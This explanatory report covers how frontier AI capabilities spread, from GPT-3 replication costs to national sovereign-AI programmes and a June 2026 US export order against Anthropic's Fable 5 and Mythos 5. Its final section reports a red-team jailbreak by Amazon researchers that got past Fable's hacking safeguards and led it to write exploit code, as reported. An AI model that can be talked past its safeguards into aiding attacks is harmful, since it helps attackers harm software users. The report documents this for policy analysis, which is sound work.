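# Why states, companies and open communities rebuild frontier AI, and why the spread is hard to stop

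## What does it mean to rebuild frontier AI, and how is it done?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A general-purpose model can summarise a contract, write a computer program and answer a chemistry exam question, whereas older systems each did a single job. GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI published in May 2020, was a frontier model then but is far behind the frontier now.

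When a laboratory shows a new capability, other companies, governments, universities and volunteers tend to try to rebuild it. Rebuilding means achieving a capability that someone else reached first, either by training a new model from scratch or by modifying an existing one. It is part of a wider process called diffusion, in which models, methods, data and the resulting capabilities spread from one actor to others.

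### What there is to copy

Today's models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training feeds the network an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights when it predicts the wrong thing. The model's abilities are stored in the weights as a result of this training, not written in by hand. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a portable disk. Anyone with that file and the chips to load it can run and change the model without asking the laboratory that made it.

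Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which later developers can adapt instead of starting from scratch. In post-training, developers refine the base model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers. This stage takes much less compute (processing power) but much more human labour.

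Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send questions to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights. The word "open" is confusing here because people use it for quite different things. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) tried to clarify the term with four non-binding labels.

| G7 label | Weights | Licence | Training code | Training data |
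|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights Available AI | Published | Restricts some uses, for example commercial ones | Not required | Not required |
| Open Weights AI | Published | Open source, no restrictions | Not required | Not required |
| Open Source AI | Published | Open source, no restrictions | Published | Published, or a detailed description where law or technique prevents sharing |
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Published | Open source, no restrictions | Published | Published in full |

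The term "open-weight model" usually means any model whose weights anyone can download, so it covers the first two rows. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation, so others can repeat the training. Someone with only the weights can run the model, study it and train it further, but doesn't have the training recipe and can't check what went into the model.

Fully open models are also rare among commercially relevant models. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) checked the licences of 68 models in spring 2026 and found that 28 were closed, 20 belonged in the top row of the table, 20 in the second row and none in the other two. Some models were borderline, such as IBM's, which come with detailed training documentation but not the training code. Because the sample covered commercially relevant models, it may well have missed research models that would qualify as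 fully open.

### Catching a level and catching a leader

A claim that a country or company has "caught up" can mean that it has matched what the frontier could do at a fixed date, such as GPT-3's abilities in May 2020. It can also mean that the country or company has matched today's frontier and is keeping pace as the frontier moves.

Frontier-level capability, in the fixed sense, is any model's ability to do what the best models could do at a stated date. Reaching that target gets easier every year because chips improve, researchers publish better methods, and somebody may release a model that is already good enough. Matching the best current models, which keep improving, gets easier only if the follower improves faster than the leader, and the leader is usually spending more.

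A fast follower is a developer that accepts some lag behind the frontier and aims to keep it short, without trying to lead. Lag is the time between the first model to reach a capability level and the follower's first model to reach it. For example, a developer that stays exactly twelve months behind for ten years reaches each level a year after the frontier does, but is never at the frontier.

Whether a model needs to reach a fixed level of capability or keep up with the frontier depends on what it is for. A tax office that wants to sort letters needs only a certain level of competence and can ignore newer releases. A company whose coding assistant competes with the newest products has to keep up, as does a security service that expects its opponents to use the best tools available. For anyone worried about misuse, the fixed level is the important one, because a model skilled enough to help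 someone build a weapon can still do so after better models appear.

### The routes

**Training from scratch** means going through both stages with one's own design and data. This route demands the most money, expertise and data. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The builder also needs a huge, cleaned collection of text and engineers who can keep one training run going across thousands of machines. This route gives the builder the most independence, because it owns the weights, knows the data and can repeat the training, but it still depends on its chip suppliers.

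**Small changes to published methods** also produce a newly trained model, but the builder starts from other people's ideas. Ben Cottier calls this incremental research in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, his study of GPT-3's spread for Rethink Priorities. The builder saves on invention and failed experiments but still has to pay for most of the compute. Cottier estimated that a full set of published training settings saves a follower about 8% of it. A real advance in method can save far more. One published in 2022, on how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it is trained on, cut the compute for a GPT-3 equivalent by a factor of about three. The builder needs much the same data as for training from scratch, and is about as independent as long as others keep publishing.

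**Adapting released weights** skips pre-training. The builder downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on its own material, such as a large collection of X-ray images or documents in a neglected language. This takes moderate compute, some skill in post-training and a modest amount of good data. Nobody can take back the weights once they are downloaded, so the builder can keep them permanently, but it has no guarantee of getting the next version. The original model was also trained on data the builder has never seen, and its licence may forbid some uses.

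**Distillation** trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Researchers have fine-tuned capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek used outputs from its reasoning model R1 to improve another of its models, V3, and that step reportedly cost about $10,000. The figure excludes V3's pre-training, and distillation is cheap only for a builder who already has a decent student. Distillation doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, but it does require a stronger model to exist already. It therefore can't advance the frontier by itself, and a builder who relies on it will need newer teachers to keep up.

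The introduction to *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* also lists **leaks and theft** among the mechanisms of diffusion. Cottier left them out of his case studies because they did not seem to have mattered up to then.

In practice, builders combine these methods. A company may adapt a downloaded model, distil a stronger one into it and then call the result its own, even though it did only the last stage of training and another developer built the model it started from.

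### How GPT-3 spread

GPT-3 is a good first case because it was a clear advance, OpenAI kept the weights private, and several groups wanted them. Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight other models closely. Seven of the nine met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which is roughly a network that is fully active on every word and learned to predict text using at least 10²³ arithmetic operations. The other two were clearly weaker but interesting for other reasons. He built a database of dates, training compute, costs and team sizes from papers and other public sources, and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Most of the costs are his own estimates, given with ranges that are often wide.

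Seven months after GPT-3's publication, DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model called Gopher. The first successful deliberate replica of GPT-3 took 23 months. This was OPT-175B, which Meta's AI researchers released in May 2022. Cottier counted a replica as successful if its scores came within 2% of the original's, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary. OPT-175B only just passed, scoring about 2% worse on average over 14 tests.

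These two numbers aren't directly comparable. The seven months run until DeepMind finished training Gopher, which it announced a year later. Counted to publication, Gopher took 19 months, only four fewer than OPT-175B, so the strongest follower looked much slower to outsiders than it was. OPT-175B's release was also limited. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Cottier guessed that hundreds to thousands of them could get access. The first GPT-3-like model he knew of that anyone could download was BLOOM, which an open international collaboration released in July 2022.

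Cottier was 85% confident that in the first two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model like it came from a company with a serious machine-learning effort and more than $10 million in capital, working alone or with universities or a state body. The only other declared attempt at replication that he found was by EleutherAI, an independent research collective, whose model had 20 billion weights instead of GPT-3's 175 billion.

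His explanation is mostly about compute.

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (range 5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
| All compute, with experiments and failures | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost of the final training run had fallen about sevenfold in two years, largely because of better chips, but most people who might have wanted to do one still couldn't afford it. Cottier estimated that compute for a typical project of this kind cost 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. But people who have done this before are harder to find than the salary bill suggests, and he ranked expertise as the second-biggest obstacle. Money and skill can also partly substitute for each other. He thought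 that only the best three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 on a compute budget of about $2 million, but that about four people with two years' experience of billion-weight models could have done it if they had $10 million to waste on mistakes.

Running a finished model cost much less than training one. Cottier estimated that running one copy of BLOOM for a day, long enough to produce 150 million English words, cost about $240 in compute. This is why releasing a model's weights changes so much, since everyone who uses them later pays only to run the model.

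In *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, Cottier (2022) ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the factor that most sped up the builders of similar models, followed by sponsored compute and then free software for training large models. Google and DeepMind had the engineers, data and chips before GPT-3 appeared, but they weren't convinced that making a language model much bigger would improve it so predictably until OpenAI published its results. Cottier concludes that attention to information matters as much as sharing it. He guessed that without OpenAI's papers, someone else would have taken another six months to build a comparable model, with a range of one to eighteen months.

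The timing and the list of builders are fairly reliable. The causal claims are less certain because they rest on a few cases of one kind of model, on interviews and on Cottier's own judgement, and he says that many of his conclusions lack hard evidence. The finding about compute seems the most reliable, for imitators and newcomers alike, since it shows up both in the costs and in who failed. The ranking of publicity above sponsorship is closer to an informed opinion.

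### What has changed since

In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3, which had come out two and a half years earlier. The delay is now much shorter. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the closed frontier by only several months, based on a 2025 measurement. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a challenger to the best frontier model. OpenUK campaigns for open technology, so its verdict calls for some caution, but nobody could have made that claim about any downloadable model in 2022.

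Distillation was not among the four mechanisms Cottier studied, but it has since become a cheap way to pass on capabilities, even those of closed models. Developers have also got better at spreading one training run over several data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that these advances have together made many projects less dependent on a single large cluster of chips. Yet the price of building a leading system from scratch has risen from Cottier's $49 million for GPT-3 to hundreds of millions of dollars. It has therefore become cheaper to match a given level of capability, even though keeping up with the frontier has become more expensive.

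### Wanting a model and being able to build one

In early 2020, Google could have built a model like GPT-3 but had little interest in doing so. EleutherAI wanted to build one but had too few chips. Neither produced such a model at that stage, and solving one's problem would not have helped the other. Publicity affects whether a group wants to build a model, while sponsored compute, free software and published weights affect whether it can.

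The same distinction applies to states. Many governments now pursue sovereign AI, meaning control over some layer of AI (the compute, the models or the data) so that they depend less on foreign suppliers. A middle power, a state other than the United States and China with real economic or diplomatic weight, may badly want this but lack both the chips and the engineers. Another may have the money but see no reason to spend it while it can subscribe to a good foreign model.

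A policy can limit the means to rebuild frontier AI while strengthening the motive. Under managed access, a developer releases a model only to users approved by the developer or a government. This limits the means by keeping the weights from everyone else. But the governments and companies left out learn that the capability exists and that they can't count on getting it, which is one of the strongest reasons they are likely to have for building their own.

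## Why do governments want models of their own?

In the first half of 2026, governments outside the United States and China launched 41 projects to build up AI under their own control, more than in the whole of 2024. The figure comes from *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), an update to the index of such projects kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Ministers give half a dozen overlapping reasons for this spending, some of which would justify much cheaper projects than others.

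### The reasons they give

A country that rents its AI from a foreign company can lose it if the company or its government cuts off access. South Korea has responded with a state-run contest to build a national model. An official called it "a critical push to ensure Korea can stand on its own", according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. The worry looked more plausible after June 2026, when the United States restricted foreign access to the newest models from the American company Anthropic.

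Armed forces and intelligence agencies have more to lose than most users if a supplier withdraws. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, recounts that Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 promises innovation "at a wartime pace" and treats advanced AI as essential to the next generation of defence. France has a defence AI programme and Ukraine is building a defence data platform. But Chatham House judges that fully home-grown AI isn't realistic for Britain, so even a strong military motive may not produce a British model.

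Governments also want the profits and jobs to stay at home. In November 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, complained that the EU was "the only place in the world where you have a non-European preference", as quoted in a study of why states pursue sovereign AI by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. India's government planned to take 1–2% of Sarvam, an AI start-up valued at $1.5 billion, in return for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The stake would be worth $15–30 million.

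Language is another motive. Frazier (2025) points out in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* that most training text is in English, so models do markedly worse in Arabic, Thai or Punjabi. Indonesia has responded with Sahabat-AI, a family of models that its backers describe as "built by Indonesians for Indonesians". India's Param-2 covers all 22 languages listed in the country's constitution.

Control of data is partly a legal question. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies based in the United States to hand over data, even if it is stored abroad. A Canadian government white paper warned in November 2025 that such foreign legal claims put the country's data sovereignty at risk. One remedy is to run the model on an "air-gapped" computer, which has no internet connection. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, used this as his selling point for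 three new Indian models in November 2026, saying "These models can be deployed on air-gapped environments", according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*.

Finally, governments want prestige. South Korea's stated goal is to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and Koreans often call the contest the selection of a "national team", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). Indian reports on the national programme cite a Stanford ranking that puts India third in AI, while Korean reports cite a comparison of each country's best models that puts South Korea third.

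### Three explanations from nuclear history

Political scientists have had a similar argument about the atomic bomb. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) objected to the near-consensus that they do so because they face military threats. He set out three explanations and thought that each fitted some cases well and others badly.

In the security model, a state builds a nuclear bomb because a rival has one, unless it trusts an ally to protect it. Its new bomb then frightens another neighbour, which builds one for the same reason.

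The domestic politics model starts with people inside the country who gain from a weapons programme, such as scientists, military services and politicians. Sagan's main case is India. China tested a bomb in 1964, but India waited until 1974, even though American intelligence had estimated that it could test one by 1967 or 1968. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi made the decision to test with a few advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister reportedly heard of the final decision only ten days before the test, which would be odd if defence had been the main purpose. Gandhi's government was very unpopular, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admits this doesn't prove his case, but he thinks it is better evidence than anyone has offered for the security model.

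In the norms model, states acquire nuclear weapons for what they symbolise. Sagan compares them to "flags, airlines, and Olympic teams", things that modern states believe they must have. France built a bomb, while West Germany, Italy and Sweden, which faced much the same Soviet threat, did not. He attributes the difference to French leaders' wish for France to remain a great power.

Military use, fear of losing access and much of the concern about data belong under security. Prestige and the cultural part of the language motive belong under norms, although language can also be a practical need, as when a hospital needs a model that understands Punjabi. Economic value can serve the whole country, but the subsidies go to particular companies and institutes, which then have a reason to ask for more. Frazier names Naver in South Korea and Siam AI in Thailand as companies that have sought state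 support for AI sovereignty. In India, Ganesh Ramakrishnan is a prominent advocate of building models from scratch. He may well be right, but he has a stake in the policy because he directs BharatGen, the largest recipient of the national AI programme's money, according to Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer*.

Sagan's warning about evidence also applies to national AI models. Leaders have an interest in claiming that they acted for national security, and scholars tend to start from a decision and look for the threat that "must" have caused it. France started secret weapons research in December 1954, yet many accounts trace its bomb to the Suez crisis of 1956. Similarly, the American restriction of June 2026 may have strengthened India's AI programme and South Korea's contest, but it can't have started either. India approved its programme in March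 2024, and South Korea's contest was under way by the end of 2025.

Not everyone accepts Sagan's account. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a later comparison of several countries, concludes that security concerns also shape domestic politics and norms, so neither can replace the security model. This seems a fair caution for AI too, since the same minister may both want a national champion and fear a cut-off.

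The comparison between bombs and models fails in at least three places, starting with the norms about building them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, building a bomb became something that pariah states did. Sagan thinks this helped persuade Ukraine to give up the more than 4,000 Soviet weapons it inherited. No comparable treaty makes a national language model disreputable, so for now prestige gives governments a reason only to build one.

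Unlike bombs, which deter by existing, models are tools that people use every day, and even a mediocre one can do useful work. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model well below the frontier, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

The third difference, which matters most for policy, is that anyone can download a good AI model, whereas no nuclear power has ever made finished bombs publicly available. A government that has the chips to run such a model can have one under its own control within a day. Wanting control is therefore a weaker reason to build a model than it was to build a bomb.

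### What the index counts

CNAS's index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, covers projects that a government backs with real resources and openly ties to national interests. The rules for inclusion, set out in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), are fairly generous. Infrastructure projects with a published budget need at least $2 million of public money, and model or data projects need $250,000. The index also counts subsidised access to compute and the adaptation of foreign models, but not regulation, press-release partnerships or ordinary purchases of commercial AI. It leaves out the United States and China.

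By this measure, the number of projects grew from one in January 2023 to 184, in 67 countries, by mid-2026. This somewhat exaggerates the growth, because the count had to start near zero: CNAS includes only projects announced or active since 1 December 2022, and older facilities only if they have had new AI investment since then. CNAS also requires sponsors to state a sovereign purpose, so the total may rise as more sponsors describe their projects that way, even if governments do much the same things as before. The recent figures are more informative. There were 41 new projects in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous six months, so the pace is high but no longer clearly rising.

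Most of these projects (59%) are for infrastructure, meaning they buy or share computing equipment. Another 32% are for models and 9% are for data. Infrastructure made up 80% of the projects launched in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous half-year. Forty per cent of the countries have only one project each, while the United Arab Emirates and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of the spending that governments have disclosed. That spending total includes announced plans as well as money already spent.

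CNAS found about 63 model projects. Only 25 disclose a base model, and 14 of those used Meta's Llama. Three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. Chinese base models were largely absent before 2025 but have since been used in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have used Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its national model with help from 01.AI, another Chinese company.

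The rest either hide their origins or train a model from scratch. CNAS puts the from-scratch share at about 40%, a record, but its own index lists only 21 such projects out of 63, or a third. The higher figure may leave out some projects of unknown origin. The number of from-scratch projects has more than doubled since the end of 2024, which CNAS attributes to governments' fear of being cut off. It also judges that all of these models lag far behind the frontier. Size is a crude guide to ability, but the difference in size is large. About two-thirds of the models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, or weights, while Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion, more than 40 times as many.

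### India, South Korea and the Emirates

India spreads its money across many small builders, South Korea makes a few large companies compete, and the Emirates spend most visibly on data centres. The Indian total in the table below comes from *Govt preparing to launch AI Mission 2.0 after $70 bn investment* in The New Indian Express. The Korean figure is the science ministry's estimate of what renting the chips would cost, reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). CNAS lists the Emirati cloud.

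| | India | South Korea | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years | Chips worth 120 billion won (very roughly $80 million) for half a year | $3.54 billion for Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud; cost of models undisclosed |
| Main builders | BharatGen, Sarvam, Socket AI and other start-ups | Teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage | Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre |
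| Main models | Param-2 (17 billion weights), EKA-1 (26 billion) | A.X K2 (688 billion weights), K-EXAONE 2.0, Solar Open2 | Falcon |
| Stated aim | "Technological sovereignty across the AI value chain" | A place among the top three AI powers | An "AI-native" government in Abu Dhabi by 2027 |

**India** set aside 44% of its AI budget for compute and 19% for models. By June 2026 it had brought more than 45,000 AI chips into a shared, subsidised pool, against an original target of 10,000. By August it had chosen proposals for 12 large models and 8 small ones, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). BharatGen, a non-profit consortium of laboratories at nine institutes, received about ₹1,059 crore in grant funding and the use of 1,400 chips. Ramakrishnan wants to go from Param-2's 17 billion weights to between 70 and 100 billion, and eventually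 to a trillion.

New Indian models are now arriving quickly. In November 2026 India's government presented EKA-1, meant for mathematics, coding and reasoning, along with two smaller models from the company ZenteiQ. On 26 November it added the Chariot-1 family, as IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported.

The quality of Indian models is harder to establish. According to Indian Defense News' *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates Indigenous AI Innovation With Sovereign Models, Compute Power* (2026), they often beat the world's leading models on tests in Indian languages. That is plausible for models trained on those languages, but the article is promotional and cites no independent check. Sarvam has also announced a service for running open-weight models, including several from China. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where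 is Its AI Industry?*, blame this on a policy that picks champions without building an industry around them. A simpler explanation is that Sarvam's customers want those models.

**South Korea** has set itself a harder task by requiring teams in its contest to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud, an early favourite, for fine-tuning foreign models. The ministry then opened an extra round for a fourth team, but in the first days none of the eliminated companies said they would reapply. One industry insider told the Korea JoongAng Daily that many companies saw limited returns for the risk.

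The technical results are still good. SK Telecom trained its first entry, A.X K1, on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. The company obtained the chips itself, so the public budget understates what the Korean effort costs. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that A.X K1's successor has 688 billion weights.

The best Korean model scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability in January 2026, when the world's best scored 51. By August the scores were 47 and 63, so the gap had narrowed from 19 points to 16. The reporter 이 gives these figures in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* and also describes Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, as the best model from any country other than the United States and China. This implies that Motif 3 was the Korean model that scored 47.

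Yet the ministry eliminated Motif in August, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*. The ministry said Motif's technology was world-class but its model had done less well on usability and practical use. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judgement for 35 and users' opinions for 25, and the ministry described the differences between the teams as tiny. Dropping the highest scorer makes more sense if the government wants a model that Korean offices and households will use, as well as one that matches the Americans and Chinese. With Motif gone, the 16-point gap probably understates how far behind the three remaining teams are.

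**The United Arab Emirates** trained its Falcon models from scratch. The training text was mostly English, according to Lawfare's survey of national models, so the desire for a model in the national language does not explain them well. The state also relied on American suppliers. It trained the models on Amazon's cloud, using about 256 Nvidia chips for the most recent version in the survey.

Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud has a similar problem. It has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and is meant to keep government data inside the country. But Oracle operates it, and the CLOUD Act applies to American companies like Oracle wherever they store data. The cloud protects Abu Dhabi against some risks, such as a cut cable or a shortage of rented capacity, but not obviously against the legal risk that worries Canada. The Emirates may not mind much. Chatham House thinks they have sided with the United States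 and are using its rivalry with China to attract investment, including a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI.

Japan, the other large spender, gives mainly economic reasons. Its working population is shrinking sharply, and it hopes AI will make the remaining workers more productive.

### China wants its own chips as well

China is in a different position because its companies already build models close to the frontier. They lack a secure supply of the best chips, which American export controls restrict. Chinese self-reliance therefore has to include hardware, a goal hardly any other government can seriously pursue. CNAS doubts that any national compute project outside China could do without American technology in the near term.

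In October 2026 the Chinese company iFlytek released Spark-X2.6, an open-weight model with 293 billion weights, and said that it had used only domestic computing equipment. Its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said this meant "truly achieving independence and controllability", according to Global Times (2026), a state newspaper. The article relays iFlytek's account of its own results without an outside test. It also describes a research team in Shenzhen that used chips from the Chinese company Huawei for the post-training of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. Post-training takes far less compute than pre-training, but the Shenzhen work would still be a step beyond running finished models on Chinese chips.

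Sagan's security model fits China's case better than most, because a rival has restricted the supply of something China needs and China is large enough to try making it at home. Domestic control matters too. Chatham House lists regime stability and control over data and the use of models among the government's aims. China also markets its AI to other governments as a route to independence. CSET reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI offers them "sovereign LLM infrastructure", meaning Chinese models on equipment in the customer's own country. The buyers keep their data at home but depend on China instead of America.

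### What the money buys

Chatham House finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate frontier AI, though one might expect many more governments to try building frontier models if they meant everything they say about independence. Outside the ten biggest spenders, a country's disclosed AI spending rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, which has to cover data centres as well as models. A leading developer can spend that much on a single system.

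Most of the reasons governments give for wanting their own models don't require a frontier model, so they can be sincere without building one. A ministry that worries about its data can run downloaded weights on its own machines. One that wants a model to handle Punjabi better can train those weights further on Punjabi text. Even a government that fears being cut off can largely protect itself by owning chips and keeping a copy of a good open-weight model, provided that somebody keeps releasing them. Only prestige, some military and intelligence work, and the hope of selling AI to the world call for something near the frontier.

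Compute also suits a government that hasn't decided whether to build its own model. A data centre can run foreign models this year and train a national one later, and universities and companies can use it in the meantime. Because compute is expensive, high spending on it doesn't by itself show that a government cares little about models. The number of projects is better evidence of priorities, and there are also many more infrastructure projects than model projects.

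Data centres give governments less independence than their price suggests. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and American companies are involved in nearly every layer of most of them. A government that builds its own data centre can stop renting from an American cloud company but still has to buy chips from an American designer. The chips it already owns will keep working after a dispute, which is a gain, but it may not be able to get replacements.

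South Korea comes closest to being an exception. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, argues that small models alone can't close the gap with the largest foreign companies, and he wants to match those companies at their own scale. In August 2026 the science ministry said it was discussing a new kind of support for a top-tier Korean model, noting that states were starting to treat AI models as national-security assets.

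## What happened when Washington cut off foreign access in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreigner could use the company's two newest models without a government licence, treating the models as national-security assets. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. The government lifted the last of the controls on 30 June, but by then politicians in several allied countries were calling the episode proof that their countries needed their own models.

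### From release to reversal

Anthropic had first shown a model called Mythos in April. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the company thought it too dangerous for general release. Instead, Anthropic let selected organisations use it to check their own code, under a programme called Project Glasswing. By early June, about 150 organisations around the world had access, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

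On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which added safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking, went to the public.

Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the White House that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that in a 1 p.m. call the company got 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat.

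The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

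After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, which he kept the right to change "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list named more than 100 American institutions. A third letter on 30 June ended the controls on both models.

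| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved American institutions |
| 1 July | The public | Approved American institutions, with talks under way about the other partners |

To get this result, Anthropic trained a new filter against Amazon's technique and promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models. In a letter reported by Reuters (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman), Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

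### The legal instrument

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a general rule would normally need. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026).

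He cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation meant to keep American technology away from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that there are public grounds for concern about those services, but it knows of no precedent for using the regulation against all foreigners.

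The order also relied on the "deemed export" rule. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The rule makes sense for an engineer who learns a secret design and could take the knowledge home. It is harder to apply to somebody who types a question into Fable and reads the answer, because the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Commerce itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

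The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, and so gradually gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. The rule on deemed exports excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes work out the source code from it. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework plausible on its face, though he wrote before the letter was public. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the matter.

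The legal theory that access to a hosted model is an export is more worrying for foreign governments than the 18-day cutoff itself. Earlier American controls on AI dealt almost entirely with chips. Under this theory, Washington can cut off any foreign customer's subscription to an American model by sending a letter.

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Even checking passports would have misclassified some users, because permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under these rules.

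Business customers were another difficulty. Many companies build a model into their own software, which sends it requests automatically. A request may result from the work of a contractor in another country whom Anthropic has never heard of. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to trace all such connections.

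The letter of 26 June avoided much of this problem by approving organisations together with their foreign employees, so nobody had to sort an approved company's staff by nationality. That works for a hundred or so institutions but would not work for a product with hundreds of millions of users, which may be why Fable had to wait until the controls ended altogether.

### Two accounts of the danger

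On 13 June, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account. He said that a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported that the administration then issued the order "reluctantly". Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition.

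Anthropic denied that the bypass did this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said it had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. By the end of the month, Anthropic had tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of them, which the first statement did not mention. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that would have remained available under any American export order.

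Anthropic has the better evidence about what the technique could do. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She was not wholly independent, because Anthropic had given her the report, and Anthropic had a motive to play down the danger because it had just filed to go public. But the government published no technical evidence of its own.

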